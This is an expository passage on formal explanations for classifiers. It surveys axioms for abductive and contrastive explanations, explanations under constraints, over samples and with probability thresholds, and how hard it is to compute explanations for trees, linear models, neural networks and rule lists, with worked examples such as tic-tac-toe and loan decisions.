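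Getting a unique explainer requires another axiom. Amgoud and colleagues consider requiring the explainer to return every sufficient set, and prove that this is incompatible with irreducibility. For the input (0,0,1,0,1), eight sets of features are sufficient, {3,5} and the seven larger sets that contain it, but irreducibility allows only {3,5}. Requiring the explainer to return every AXp instead does single out one explainer, but some inputs have far too many AXps for a person to read.

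### Axioms for explaining a class

The seven properties concern explanations of single predictions. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) instead ask why a classifier assigns a class in general. Their explainers take a class and return a set of reasons for it, each a set of feature values. Their example uses the same four facts about college applicants as Shih and colleagues' example, but with different rules. The facts are a passed entrance exam (E), a first application (F), work experience (W) and good grades (G).

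```
IF E = 1 AND F = 0                        THEN admit
IF E = 1 AND F = 1 AND W = 1              THEN admit
IF E = 1 AND F = 1 AND W = 0 AND G = 1    THEN admit
IF E = 1 AND F = 1 AND W = 0 AND G = 0    THEN deny
IF E = 0                                  THEN deny
```

A value is core to a class if every input in the class has it. E = 1 is core to "admit", but nothing is core to "deny", because some denied applicants have no value in common. A value is relevant to a class if changing it alone can take some input out of the class. W = 1 is relevant to "admit", since some applicants get in only because of their work experience.

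Five of the ten axioms are versions of properties already defined: success, non-triviality (which they call explainability), irreducibility, feasibility and coherence. Feasibility now means that at least one input in the class fits the reason. The other five are new:

- Representativity: every input in the class fits at least one of the reasons.
- Relevance: every value in a reason is relevant to the class.
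- Coreness: every value in a reason is core to the class.
- Exhaustivity: every relevant value appears in some reason.
- Completeness: every core value appears in some reason.

No definition can satisfy both coreness and exhaustivity. W = 1 is relevant to "admit", so exhaustivity requires it to appear, but coreness excludes it because it isn't core. Coreness, success and explainability can't all hold either. "Deny" has no core values, so under coreness its only possible reason is the empty one. Explainability rules out empty reasons, but success requires at least one reason.

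An explainer therefore has to return either sufficient reasons or necessary reasons. It satisfies feasibility, representativity and coherence exactly when its explanations are sufficient reasons and every input in the class has at least one. The rules of a decision set meet these conditions if the set has no negative overlap and has a rule for every input. Coreness leads to necessary reasons, which an input must satisfy to belong to the class. Passing the exam is the only non-empty necessary reason for admission, and denial has no non-empty one.

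One explainer in the first family returns every irreducible sufficient reason. It satisfies all the axioms except coreness. For "admit", it returns {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, W = 1} and {E = 1, G = 1}. Amgoud and Ben-Naim write that these reasons correspond to the preconditions of the rules. If they mean the preconditions as written, this is a mistake, because the second and third rules contain unneeded conditions, which a reader of the rules is likely to copy into an explanation. For example, anyone who has passed the exam and has work experience is admitted, whether or not it is their first application.

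They also claim that this explainer is the only one with irreducibility, feasibility, representativity and coherence. This is too strong as stated, and the minimal form of McTavish and colleagues gives a counterexample. For the function "if x1 = 1, predict x2, otherwise predict x3", that form omits the irreducible reason "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1", because the other two reasons cover every input that fits it. An explainer that returned only those two would still have all four properties. Singling out the explainer that returns every irreducible reason therefore requires a further axiom against omissions.

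### Axioms for the WHYNOT question

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, apply the same method to the WHYNOT question. They consider explainers that answer with a set of feature values, which may or may not come from the input. They propose nine axioms. Success, non-triviality, feasibility and coreness are as before, with coreness referring to the class that the model predicted. The others are:

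- Equivalence: any two inputs of the same class get the same answers. (Invariance is different, because it compares two models, not two inputs.)
- Sceptical validity: changing exactly the input's values that are in the answer always changes the class, whatever the new values are.
- Novelty: the answer has no value in common with the input.
- Strong validity: every input that has the values in the answer gets a different class from the one predicted.
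- Weak validity: putting the answer's values into this particular input changes its class.

No explainer can satisfy all the axioms in any of these seven sets:

```
1. success, non-triviality, coreness
2. success, feasibility, sceptical validity
3. success, novelty, strong validity
4. success, non-triviality, feasibility, novelty
5. success, feasibility, weak validity
6. success, non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility
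7. success, non-triviality, equivalence, novelty
```

Success is in every set because an explainer that never answers satisfies the other eight axioms. Some of the conflicts are obvious. In set 4, a non-empty answer can't be part of the input and also share nothing with it. In set 5, replacing an input's values with those same values changes nothing.

For Set 3, suppose that a lender approves a loan only for applicants with a high income and a long credit history, and refuses an applicant with a high income and a short history. The only answer that guarantees approval for everyone it describes is "high income and long history". But she already has a high income, so part of that answer isn't new. The answer "long history" is new, but it doesn't guarantee approval, because an applicant with a long history may have a low income. No answer can both guarantee approval for everyone it describes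 and list only what she must change.

### Beach, mountain or cinema

The axioms separate five types of answer, which Amgoud and Cooper illustrate with a classifier that recommends where to take a friend. It has two features, the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
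| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the classifier recommends the cinema. The next table gives the five types, the axioms that characterize each of them, and the answers for this input that mention only one feature:

| Type | Meaning | Axioms | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every input in the class has | Coreness, non-triviality | none |
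| Local necessary | Values of the input whose replacement always changes its class | Feasibility, sceptical validity | none |
| Global sufficient | Values that guarantee a different class | Strong validity | hot |
| Local sceptical sufficient | New values that guarantee a different class | Novelty, strong validity | hot |
| Local credulous sufficient | New values that change the class of this input | Novelty, weak validity | hot; skiing |

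Skiing is only a credulous answer. It changes the recommendation to the mountain if the weather stays freezing, but it doesn't rule out the cinema in general, because a friend who likes skiing gets the cinema in mild weather. "Freezing and skiing" does rule out the cinema, but it isn't entirely new because the weather was already freezing, so it is a global sufficient answer, not a sceptical one.

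This input has no necessary reason of either kind, even if an answer can include both features. The inputs that lead to the cinema have no value in common, so there is no global necessary reason. A local one would have to be the temperature, the activity or both. But the recommendation is still the cinema if the temperature changes to mild, if the activity changes to climbing, or if they change to mild and skiing. So "If it weren't freezing, you'd go somewhere else" is false, and so are the corresponding sentences about the activity and about both features.

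On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, "mild" and "climbing" are both local necessary reasons for recommending the mountain, because replacing either one with any other value changes the recommendation.

If every feature has only two values, as in tic-tac-toe, there is only one way to change a feature. Each CXp then gives a local necessary reason, made of the old values, and a credulous sufficient one, made of the new values. With three values, a CXp may not give a necessary reason. For the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, {temperature} and {activity} are both CXps, although neither "freezing" nor "reading" is a necessary reason. Amgoud and Cooper list a change to hot as the only contrastive explanation here, but a change to skiing also meets their definition, so experts can miss an answer by inspection even when a model has only nine inputs.

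Amgoud and Cooper also use the term "sufficient reason" differently, for a reason that rules out the predicted class, as "hot" rules out the cinema. Most authors use it for an AXp, which here is "freezing and reading" and guarantees the cinema.

They conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to fit people's preferences best. For example, on a hot day, the one answer "if it weren't hot" covers both mild and freezing weather, whereas the same input has eight global sufficient answers. But they infer this from earlier research on people's preference for short explanations and don't test their own five types on anyone. Nearly all existing explainers for WHYNOT questions return credulous answers. This is understandable, since someone asking how to get a different result usually wants some answer, and a credulous one always exists.

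### What justifies an axiom

No theorem can show that an axiom is desirable, so its proposer has to argue for it some other way. Most of these axioms rest on intuition, occasionally supported by an example like the platypus. Intuition is a reasonable start, but it can mislead. Cooper and Amgoud reject empty explanations as uninformative. But if a lender's model refuses everybody, the only AXp is the empty set, which correctly indicates that nothing in the application made any difference. A refused applicant would surely want to know that.

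People's intuitions also depend on their purposes. Invariance seems right to a borrower who wants to know which facts about her mattered, but an engineer looking for a fault in a decision tree may need an explanation that changes when the order of the tests changes.

One could judge axioms by what people want to do with the explanations. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call existing axioms "meaningful sanity checks" but object that these don't establish whether an explanation is correct or useful for a given purpose. They mainly criticize tools such as SHAP and LIME, but they make a similar complaint about decision trees and other simple models, writing that "what concrete interpretations such models are thought to afford is rarely stated".

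One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may have to use age to interpret a reading. If it flags a 30-year-old with a reading of 140 but not a 70-year-old with the same reading, the AXp for the 30-year-old has to include her age. This AXp correctly answers the WHY question and has all seven properties, but a doctor who took it to mean that age is related to the disease would be wrong.

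Haufe and colleagues propose a different requirement, that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the real outcome. An abductive explanation (AXp) can violate this requirement without being faulty, because it describes the model and not the disease. Someone checking how the model works needs to see that it uses age, even if age is not associated with the disease. But axioms about the model alone cannot ensure that an explanation identifies risk factors for the disease.

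Procaccia (2019), in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, argues that the main role of axioms in practice should be to help explain outcomes to the people affected. He complains that economists often choose axioms from the designer's point of view. Several of the seven properties do well by Procaccia's standard. Sufficiency lets a lender tell a refused applicant, "Anyone with these same values would have been refused too." Irreducibility lets the lender add that none of those values could be left out without losing that guarantee. Invariance is harder to put in terms an applicant would care about, though she might be glad to know that the reason doesn't depend on how a programmer arranged the tests.

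Evidence about people could matter more for some axioms than for others. If an experiment showed that readers learn as much from a full path as from an irreducible answer, the case for irreducibility would be much weaker. The same result wouldn't justify an insufficient answer, because someone who takes "x3 = 1" as a guarantee will be wrong about (1,1,1), however clear and satisfying the explanation seems.

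### Whether the axioms assume their conclusion

A critic could object that the comparison favors AXps by design, because feasibility, sufficiency and irreducibility together are the definition of an AXp. Some of the theorems about WHYNOT questions have the same problem. Strong validity and the definition of a global sufficient reason are the same formula, so the theorem connecting them adds nothing. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite the economist William Thomson, who warns about this way of working and advises researchers to start from the properties they think important, not from the wish to find a neat characterization of one particular mechanism.

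One doesn't have to assume sufficiency, because Amgoud and colleagues show that it follows from success, feasibility and coherence. Suppose an explainer has these three properties and returns E as an explanation for an input v. Let y be any input that has the values in E.

1. By success, the explainer also returns some explanation E′ for y.
2. By feasibility, y has the values in E′.
3. Both E and E′ therefore fit y.
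4. By coherence, explanations of different classes never fit the same input, so v and y have the same class.

Since y could be any input that has the values in E, E is sufficient. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove a similar result for explanations of classes, with representativity in place of success.

This reply is strong because coherence is defined without reference to guarantees. Someone who has never heard of AXps may want every prediction to have an explanation, made of facts about the input, that doesn't clash with the explanations of other predictions. That requirement alone means explanations must be sufficient sets. It also means that finding a better explanation for some other input can't repair the three-rule list. If x3 = 1 explains why (0,1,1) gets 0, then any explanation of why (1,1,1) gets 1 will clash with it, because both explanations will fit (1,1,1).

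The reply doesn't cover irreducibility, which still needs its own argument. Without irreducibility, the entire input would be an acceptable explanation, and so would the tree path, except that it lacks invariance. The case for AXps over paths therefore depends on how much one values short answers and answers that don't change with the form of the model. The axioms make this dependence clear but don't settle how much either property should matter.

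The axioms also presuppose a particular form of explanation. All these explainers return sets of feature values, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim justify as "easy to interpret by humans". For the tree that sorts points by whether y is greater than x, this form excludes the most helpful explanation before any axiom applies.

Coherence is itself open to dispute. People say that a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk and that an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs. Taken literally, these explanations clash, since a platypus does both, but hardly anyone is misled. Everyday explanations often clash in this way because they leave out whatever the listener can fill in. Someone who accepts such explanations can reject coherence, and then the argument for sufficiency fails. Coherence is harder to reject in a bank or a hospital, where people may apply the stated reason for one decision to the next case.

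The example of the mouse and the eagle also depends on the platypus existing. If no animal both gave milk and laid eggs, the two explanations could never apply to the same animal. They would still be incoherent under the definition above, because feature space contains every combination of values, including those that never occur.

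## Which inputs an explanation must hold for

An abductive explanation (AXp) has to hold even for combinations of feature values that never occur, and there can be many. Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe can hold an x, an o or nothing, which makes 3^9 = 19,683 combinations, but a game can end on only 958 of them. An AXp for a model that used all nine squares would have to hold even for boards that no game could produce.

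An explanation that has to hold for fewer inputs can often be shorter. Someone then has to decide which inputs to leave out, and the explanation may be wrong if the model receives one of them.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

Suppose, for illustration, that in the tic-tac-toe tree x5 = 1 whenever x3 = 1, so x never holds the bottom-right corner without the top-right. Real games don't obey this constraint. Without the constraint, the only AXp for the input (0,0,1,0,1) is {3,5}, because x3 = 1 also holds for inputs such as (0,0,1,0,0), which the tree classifies as 0. The constraint rules out all such inputs, so x3 = 1 alone guarantees the predicted win.

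Cooper and Amgoud call an answer like this an AXpc, a definition they take from earlier work. Write C for the set of inputs that satisfy the constraints. A set S of features is sufficient under the constraints if

```
∀x ∈ C:  [xi = vi for every i in S]  →  κ(x) = c
```

and it is an AXpc if it is also irreducible. Every AXp contains at least one AXpc, so constraints can shorten an AXp but never force anyone to lengthen it.

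Constraints can also produce strange new explanations. If we replace the first constraint with another invented one, that x lacks the bottom-left corner only if it holds both right-hand corners, the AXpcs for (0,0,1,0,1) become {3} and {4}. Here {4} means that the tree predicts a win because x lacks the bottom-left corner. That explanation is correct for every possible board, but the tree never counts a missing corner in x's favour.

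Cooper and Amgoud call such answers superfluous and remove them by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that an answer fits. Of the 20 inputs that the new constraint allows, x3 = 1 covers 12. The literal x4 = 0 covers only four, all among those 12. A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient answer whose coverage doesn't lie strictly inside that of another sufficient answer for the same input, so {4} is excluded and {3} remains.

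This can remove a huge number of explanations. In the 21-feature version of one of their examples, a classifier repeats the value of its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. If every feature is 1, any ten of those 20 form an AXpc, which makes 184,756 AXpcs besides the last feature alone. The last feature alone covers everything that the other AXpcs cover, so it is the only irreducible coverage-based explanation.

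Two irreducible answers can still have exactly the same coverage. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define preferred explanations, which keep one answer from each such group. They also add three properties to success, non-triviality, irreducibility and coherence:

- Consistency: an explanation doesn't itself break a constraint.
- Independence: if one explanation of a prediction implies another under the constraints, the second also implies the first.
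- Non-equivalence: no two explanations of a prediction have the same coverage.

| Property | AXp | AXpc | Irreducible coverage-based | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence | no | no | yes | yes |
| Non-equivalence | yes | no | no | yes |

Only the explainer that returns preferred explanations has all seven properties. Coherence is easier to satisfy under constraints than in the full feature space, because two explanations conflict only if some possible input fits both. If the constraints ruled out the platypus, the explanations of the mouse and the eagle would be coherent.

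However, coverage doesn't depend on which features the model uses. Suppose x always holds the top-middle square together with the top-right corner. Then "bottom-right and top-middle" has the same coverage as "bottom-right and top-right", and either could be a preferred explanation, although the tree never tests the top-middle square. An AXp can't include a feature that the model ignores, and losing that guarantee is a serious drawback. If a constraint tied race to age and criminal history, an AXpc for Rudin's example of a re-arrest model could include race, which the model doesn't use, and still meet the definition of an AXpc.

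Constraints also make explanations harder to compute. For classifiers in general, checking that a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete. One counterexample disproves sufficiency, but proving it means ruling out every possible counterexample. For a coverage-based explanation, a program must also show that every candidate with wider coverage fails on some possible input. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is complete for the class Π₂ᴾ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than co-NP. Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most one such check per feature, and making it irreducible adds at most two calls per feature to a solver for logical formulas.

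Sufficiency is normally easy to test for a decision tree, but complicated constraints on the inputs can make it hard. A path to another class then matters only if some possible input follows it, and this can be difficult to determine.

Someone must also know the constraints. A typing error in a hospital's records could violate even a constraint that seems safe, such as "pregnant patients are women". An AXp would still hold for the mistyped record, whereas an AXpc might not.

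### Checking only a sample

Checking an explanation only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, avoids having to write constraints down. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this is mathematically the same as assuming that no input outside the sample can occur.

The program has the advantage of needing only the model's predictions, so an outsider could run it even on a secret model such as COMPAS. For a sample of m inputs with n features, checking whether a set is sufficient takes on the order of mn steps, and finding an irreducible one takes at most on the order of mn² steps.

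The disadvantage is that answers for opposite classes can fit the same unseen input. Suppose the sample for the tic-tac-toe tree contains just two boards:

```
(0,0,1,0,1)   predicted 1
(0,1,0,0,0)   predicted 0
```

Within this sample, x3 = 1 is enough to explain the first prediction, and x2 = 1 the second. But (0,1,1,0,0) has both values, so it matches a reason to predict a win and a reason not to. The tree predicts 0, but the reason for that prediction is no better than the other, since holding the top-left corner never counts against x.

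A larger sample doesn't necessarily prevent this. Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. Every animal in it that gives milk is a mammal and every one with feathers is a bird, so "gives milk" explains why the antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" explains why the crow is a bird. The dataset contains no feathered animal that gives milk, but the feature space does, and both explanations would apply to that animal.

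They prove that no sample-based explainer can always satisfy success, feasibility, coherence and irreducibility together. A miniature zoo shows why:

| Animal | Milk | Feathers | Fins | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope | 1 | 0 | 0 | mammal |
| Crow | 0 | 1 | 0 | bird |
| Trout | 0 | 0 | 1 | fish |

Each animal in this sample has exactly two irreducible explanations, one citing the feature it has and the other citing the two it lacks. If the explainer cites what the antelope has and what the crow has, an animal with both milk and feathers fits both explanations. If it cites what each of them lacks, an animal with none of the three features fits both. The same happens with any other pair. With three animals, the explainer must use the same kind of explanation for at least two, so those explanations will clash.

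Amgoud and colleagues give up irreducibility to keep coherence. Their irrefutable explainer returns only answers that can never apply to the same input as a sample-based answer for another class. For the antelope, one such answer includes 14 of the 16 features, among them that it has four legs, isn't venomous and doesn't live in water. Leaving out any of the 14 would allow a conflict with an answer for another class. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that a user learns little from an answer this long.

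Another of their explainers fits a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole sample, then explains that tree over all of feature space. Such a tree always exists, though it may have to overfit. For the zoo data, the tree tests milk first, so "gives milk" again explains the antelope. Any explanation of the crow must now include "doesn't give milk", because otherwise the same animal could fit both explanations.

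These answers are coherent, but they describe a second model, which may disagree with the original outside the sample. Amgoud and colleagues call the second model "essentially an arbitrary choice". Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another therefore applies.

Sample-based answers also change as the sample grows. Adding (0,1,1,0,0) to the two boards would refute the explanation x3 = 1, whereas no new input could refute an AXp. An answer that holds only for the sample may be the best anyone can get for a black box, but for a decision tree, sampling gives up a guarantee that a program could check quickly by going through the paths.

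### Allowing exceptions

A third proposal keeps the whole feature space but lets the explanation fail for some of it. A set S is a probabilistic explanation with threshold δ if

```
Pr[ κ(x) = c  |  xi = vi for every i in S ]  ≥  δ
```

If one fixes the features in S and draws the others at random, the class stays the same with probability at least δ. Most of this research assumes that all combinations of feature values are equally likely. When δ = 1, this is the ordinary definition of a sufficient set.

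The aim is to shorten explanations that would otherwise be too long to follow. For the tic-tac-toe input (0,0,1,0,1), where the tree predicts a win, the probabilities are as follows:

| Features held | Probability of a predicted win |
|---|---|
| x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 | 1 |
| x3 = 1 | 7/8 (88%) |
| none | 25/32 (78%) |
| x2 = 0 | 11/16 (69%) |
| x1 = 0 | 9/16 (56%) |

If δ is 0.85, x3 = 1 is enough, so the explanation needs only one corner instead of two. The statement "x holds the bottom-right corner" applies to 16 inputs and is wrong for two of them.

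If δ is 0.75, the empty set is enough to explain a win, because the tree predicts a win for 78% of all inputs. The same threshold is much stricter for the other class. For (0,0,1,0,0), where the tree predicts 0, an explanation needs at least three features to reach 75%. A user who sets one threshold for a whole model may therefore get empty explanations for the common class and long ones for the rare class.

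The table also shows that holding another feature can lower the probability. It is 78% when no features are held and 69% when we hold the fact that x lacks the top-left corner. With ordinary sufficient sets, holding more features never breaks the guarantee, and the deletion algorithm relies on this.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a small example where deletion fails. It has three yes-or-no features, and their probabilities imply that the tree predicts 1 unless exactly two features are 1. For the input (1,1,1), the probability of keeping the prediction is:

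- 1 if all three features are held
- 1/2 if any two are held
- 5/8 if none is held

With δ = 5/8, the algorithm starts with all three features and tries to free one. Freeing any of them lowers the probability to 1/2, so it stops and returns all three, even though the empty set meets the threshold. To reach the empty set, it would have had to go through sets that don't meet the threshold.

Deletion still works for the tic-tac-toe tree because the tree is monotone, meaning that giving x another square never turns a predicted win into a 0. Suppose a set S and some smaller set inside it both meet the threshold for a predicted win. If S includes a square that x lacks, freeing that square can't lower the probability. If S includes only squares that x holds, freeing any of them outside the smaller set leaves the probability at least as high as it is for the smaller set. Some single deletion succeeds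 in both cases, so the algorithm can't stop at S.

For decision trees in general, Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an irreducible probabilistic explanation unless P = NP. By contrast, the deletion algorithm finds one in polynomial time when δ = 1. Their proof treats δ as part of the input, and they leave open whether the task is also hard for a particular fixed δ. Finding the smallest explanation is hard for every fixed δ, including 1.

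They also identify trees for which both tasks are feasible. In these trees, each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, so a program can work upwards from the leaves and treat the subtrees almost separately. In the tic-tac-toe tree, each subtree shares at most two features with the rest. For other trees, they translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Their experiments suggest that this works on practical examples, even though the problem is hard in theory.

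Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. They start from the fact that the probability for a given set of features is easy to calculate in a tree. Because paths never overlap, a program can count the inputs that fit both the set and each path, then add up the counts for the paths that lead to the predicted class. In their example, holding one feature fixed leaves 16 inputs, 15 of which reach that class. The probability is 15/16, or about 94%, so this feature is enough when δ = 0.93, whereas the AXp needs two.

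They then run the deletion algorithm anyway and call the result locally minimal, because no single feature can be removed, though a larger group might be. In their experiments, these results were irreducible with rare exceptions, which makes the hardness theorem less worrying for someone who only wants a reasonably short answer. Later work, such as *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), studies other models.

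The threshold's meaning depends on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. With the first invented constraint, x3 = 1 guarantees a predicted win, but the uniform calculation puts the probability of a predicted win at 88% because it includes inputs that can't occur. A figure based on real frequencies could be higher or lower. Izza and colleagues note that those frequencies are not readily available, and Arenas and colleagues leave correlated features to future work.

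It also matters which combinations are the exceptions. A doctor might accept an explanation that fails for 5% of combinations if they are all bizarre, but not if they include a common type of patient, and the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. A refused applicant who is given a probabilistic reason may also find that the lender approved somebody with exactly the same stated values, which an AXp rules out.

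### Exact values and ranges

Using a range of values can also make an explanation more informative without weakening its guarantee. An AXp holds each feature at the input's exact value. Suppose a lender approves everyone aged at least 40, and ages in the data run from 18 to 96. For a 52-year-old, the AXp is "age = 52", which guarantees approval but covers only one of the 79 possible ages. "Age at least 40" gives the same guarantee for 57 of them, so a reader can see that a 45-year-old would also get the loan.

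Ranges taken from a tree's path help, but they can be narrower than necessary. For the 25-year-old with two prior offences, the path in the re-arrest tree allows two or three offences. Izza and colleagues remark that "at least two" would also be enough at that age, because an earlier test already predicts re-arrest for anyone with more than three. They left such extensions to future work.

*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) defines answers of this kind for any classifier with a finite number of values per feature. Its example is Susan, a patient aged 55 or over who has blood type A and is overweight. A classifier labels her as susceptible to a disease. The ordinary sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has type A, which might lead a reader to think that type A itself is the risk. But the classifier would also label her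 as susceptible if she had type B, so the general sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has type A or B.

To define these answers, Ji and Darwiche start from the complete reason, which joins all the AXps with "or". It uses only the input's exact values. They replace it with a general reason, the weakest condition that guarantees the class and that one can build with "and" and "or" from statements that are true of the input. "Type A or B" is true of Susan, so the general reason may use it. The conditions are related as follows, where each arrow means "implies":

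```
input  →  complete reason  →  general reason  →  class
```

Another patient satisfies the general reason if she is in the susceptible class and stays there no matter which of her values are changed to Susan's. To satisfy the complete reason, she must stay in the class no matter how the values on which she differs from Susan are changed. An underweight patient over 55 with type B blood satisfies the general reason but not the complete one, because changing her blood type to Susan's type A keeps her in the class, but changing it to type O takes her out.

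General reasons also improve answers to the WHYNOT question, because they describe changes that always alter the classification, not just features where some change does. One contrastive explanation for Susan is that changing both her weight and her blood type can change the classification. With two other weights and three other blood types, there are six ways to change both, but only some work. If she became underweight and had type AB, for example, the classifier would still judge her susceptible. The general version gives the condition "overweight, or type A, B or AB". She can violate it only by having type O and being either of normal weight or underweight, and both combinations change the classification.

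General reasons are the same as ordinary ones when every feature has only two values, so they make no difference to the tic-tac-toe tree. Ji and Darwiche point out that general reasons also conflict with the feasibility axiom, which allows an explanation to contain only the input's own values. This seems to be a fault in the axiom, since "age at least 40" is just as true of a 52-year-old as "age = 52".

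A drawback of using ranges is that there can be many more answers to choose from. For the tree that predicts whether y is greater than x, the only AXp for the point (30,70) is x = 30 and y = 70. With ranges, the answer could be that x is at most 30 and y is at least 31, or that x is at most 31 and y is at least 32, and so on up to 69 and 70. This gives 40 answers, and in each of them, neither range can be widened without narrowing the other. Each is far more informative than the AXp, but none of them compares x with y.

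## Whether a model is interpretable because its explanations are cheap to compute

A program can quickly find an abductive explanation (AXp) for a decision tree's prediction, but doing the same for a large neural network may take far too long. People often call linear models more interpretable than deep neural networks without defining "interpretable". *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a definition based on this difference in difficulty, in which one kind of model is more interpretable than another if answering questions about its predictions takes less computation.

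### Grades of difficulty

Complexity theory grades a problem by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model itself. The proposal uses five classes of problem:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. "Can changing at most five features alter this prediction?" is in NP, because a suitable changed input proves that the answer is yes.
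- coNP contains the problems for which a program can check a proof of "no" in polynomial time. "Is this set of features sufficient?" is in coNP, because one counterexample proves that it isn't.
- Σ₂ᴾ, at the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. "Is there a sufficient set of at most five features?" is an example. Someone who proposes a set must still show that it is sufficient, which may be hard in itself.
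- #P contains counting problems, such as how many of the inputs with certain values get class 1.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

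Barceló and colleagues graded four questions for models with yes-or-no features:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get class 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

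The smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a linear model. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a high income, 4 for a long credit history and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant with all three has 9. A program ranks the features by how many points she would lose if each one changed, then holds them fixed in that order until changes to the others can't bring her below 6. If it fixes only her income, she could drop to 4 points. If it also fixes her credit history, she keeps at least 8, so these two features are the smallest sufficient set. The same ranking gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, since losing the high income alone would leave her with 5 points.

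Trees have no fixed ranking of features, because how much a feature helps depends on which others are held fixed. A prediction can also have exponentially many abductive explanations (AXps), and the deletion algorithm may miss the smallest. *ReasonX* objects that computing sufficient reasons is "generally intractable". For ordinary decision trees, finding a smallest sufficient reason is intractable, but finding an irreducible one, from which no feature can be dropped, takes polynomial time. If the reason is allowed exceptions, where it holds but the prediction differs, even an irreducible one is NP-hard to find. How interpretable a tree is by this measure can therefore change with a small change in the kind of explanation required.

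Counting is easy for trees because a program can add up the inputs path by path. For linear models, the program has to count the combinations of weights that reach a threshold, which is hard if the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, as on most scorecards, it can go through the features one at a time and record how many ways each total can be reached. Barceló and colleagues prove that this makes counting feasible, so the #P classification has little bearing on a typical scorecard.

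The grades on all four questions support the common opinion that trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Linear models also do better than networks on every question except counting. Neither trees nor linear models are better overall, because trees are better for counting and linear models are better for finding a smallest sufficient set.

These classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory to measure how difficulty depends on a quantity such as the number of layers. They show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36. This result assumes that the weights have few digits and relies on another unproved conjecture.

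### Why rule lists can be hard

People usually count rule lists as interpretable, but they do badly on this measure. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that no polynomial-time method can find one AXp for every rule list unless P = NP. They first show how to turn a logical formula into a list. Take this formula, in which each bracket is called a clause:

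(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)

Each clause becomes a rule that predicts 0 if the clause is false. The default predicts 1.

```
IF x1 = 0 AND x2 = 0        THEN 0
ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x3 = 0   THEN 0
ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x3 = 1   THEN 0
ELSE                             1
```

The list predicts 1 exactly when every clause is true. For the input (0,0,0), the first rule applies and predicts 0. Answering the WHYNOT question requires finding values that make the whole formula true, such as (1,0,1). Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem.

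The WHY question is hard for a related reason. If the formula has no solution, the list predicts 0 for every input, so the only AXp is the empty set. If it has a solution, the empty set isn't sufficient. A fast way to find an AXp for a prediction of 0 would therefore give a fast way to tell whether the formula has a solution, by checking whether the AXp is empty. The problem remains hard even if no rule has more than three conditions, so each rule can be easy to read. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that decision sets are also hard to explain, even if they have no conflicting rules.

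In practice, a SAT solver can explain such lists quickly. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists on data from 72 datasets. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the largest formula had almost four million clauses. On a laptop, their program found every AXp and CXp for every instance within 30 minutes per list. The largest number of AXps for one list was 72,838, an average of less than 0.03 seconds each.

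The tests left out algorithms that produce very sparse lists, including Rudin's, because lists with only a couple of rules were of no interest. Such lists would have been even easier to explain. Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests belongs to a class of models that are hard to explain in general, but anyone with a little patience can work out its AXps.

Judging interpretability by complexity class has a serious weakness. A class describes how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows as models get larger, so it can't grade a single model and may not describe the models people use. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and suggest looking for the quantities that make a model hard to explain in practice. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) does this for decision trees, sets and lists. It finds that some explanations take a prohibitive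 amount of computation even for these models, while others can be computed efficiently under the right conditions.

### One prediction or the whole model

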